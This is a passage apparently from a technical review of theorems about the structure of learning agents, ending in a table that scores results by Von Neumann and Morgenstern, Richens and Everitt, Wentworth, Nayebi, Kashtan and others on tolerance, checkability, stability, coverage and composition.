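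The outcome also depends on what the learner evaluates, so two learners that receive the same rewards can end up with different policies. A theorem that mentions only the reward would not account for this. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners which assign values to whole policies converge to the best policy among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) follows up Bell and colleagues' result with an agent that plans for the worst case, and tests it on simple problems of this type.

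### How the main theorems score

The scores below are judgements. A theorem without an error bound gets "no" for composition because it has no error estimate to pass on. "Partly" under coverage means the theorem applies to every system that performs well enough, but doesn't show that training produces one. Kashtan and colleagues get "yes" for coverage because they analyse evolution itself, though only for linear systems. Nayebi gets "yes" for checkability because an evaluator who can repeat the tests can estimate average regret. Wentworth and Lorell get "partly" for stability because observers still have to agree on the observable variables.

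| Topic | Theorem | Tolerance | Checkability | Stability | Coverage | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| World models | Richens and Everitt, changed environments | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| World models | Richens and colleagues, many goals | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Memory | Wentworth, Gooder Regulator | No | No | No | No | No |
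| Memory | Nayebi, average regret | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Modularity | Kashtan and colleagues, varying goals | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Abstraction | Wentworth and Lorell, natural latents | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
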